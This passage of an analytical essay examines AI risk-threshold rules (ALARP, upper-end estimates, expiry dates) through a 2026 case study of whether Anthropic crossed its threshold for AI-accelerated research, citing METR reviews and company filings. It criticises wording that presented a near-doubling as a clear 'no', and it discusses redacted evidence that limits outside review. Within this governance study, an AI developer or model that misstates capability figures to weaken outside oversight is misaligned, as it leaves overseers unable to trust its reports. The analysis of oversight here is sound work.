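| $0.2 billion | $450 million | $133 million | 3.4 years |
| $0.7 billion | $325 million | $467 million | About 8 months |
| $3 billion | None (a gain of $250 million) | $2 billion | Immediate |

If the harm is at the low end, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the delay's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the harm is at the high end, the delay is worthwhile from the first day. Given this uncertainty, a three-month delay seems reasonable, but a three-year delay would not.

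In the sum, a dollar of benefit to one person offsets a dollar of harm to another, which is hard to defend if the benefits go to the developer's customers and the losses to fraud victims. The sum also includes only the benefits and harms the developer can foresee.

Many industries avoid an all-or-nothing choice by setting two limits on risk. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). If the limits were $0.1 billion and $1 billion, a developer with an estimated risk of $0.5 billion would have to adopt a $50 million safeguard that prevented $200 million of harm, but not a $2 billion one that prevented $10 million. Critics say that "grossly" is too vague and that the principle can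 encourage excessive caution. But under ALARP, a developer whose risk is already below the higher limit may still have to reduce it further.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

We can test these rules on a real decision from November 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

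The threshold concerns a risk source, because faster research harms nobody directly but could leave people less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describe how the company's position developed:

| 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI has made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
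| August | Private version of the report | Best estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress |

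Zinner points out that the last two rows can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

METR, which had read the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

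This criticism is convincing. The public wording accurately described the best estimate, but it presented a near tie as a clear "no". Under the upper-end rule, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed in August, because it admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. That rule especially suits an early warning, since a false alarm mostly leads to extra scrutiny. The low catastrophic risk is no reason to deny the crossing either, since capability and risk thresholds measure different things.

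METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought the pace had about doubled, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

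Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress alone. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but METR's choice of comparison period leaves some doubt. The policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR's period may include a slow stretch. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above that period's average, a speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

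It also matters which speed-up the threshold measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra estimates that researchers might have to work around 10 times faster to double overall progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. The polls are therefore consistent with a doubling of overall progress, and a company that relied on them would have declared the threshold crossed much too early.

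Anthropic was right to act on expected progress. A threshold that requires proof gives a late warning when what it measures is speeding up. At twice the old pace, four months bring eight months' worth of progress. But a forecast is hard to check, and the company making it can choose a convenient time to announce it. If the company published its forecast with a range and a date, outsiders could later compare it with what happened.

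The case also shows why expiry dates are useful. The August report covered models from mid-July, so its evidence was almost four months old when METR's review appeared in November. A three-month limit would have required an update in October.

Outside review worked reasonably well, since METR noticed the difference between the public and private wording and was free to publish its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is real, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main question. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a good deal in its August report, some of it alarming.

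It is less clear what should happen when a model reaches the threshold. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. Flexibility is useful when a threshold is as hard to measure as this one, but it makes the company's next step hard to predict. Anthropic paused releases on 30 November, twenty days after it announced that it had met the threshold, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.
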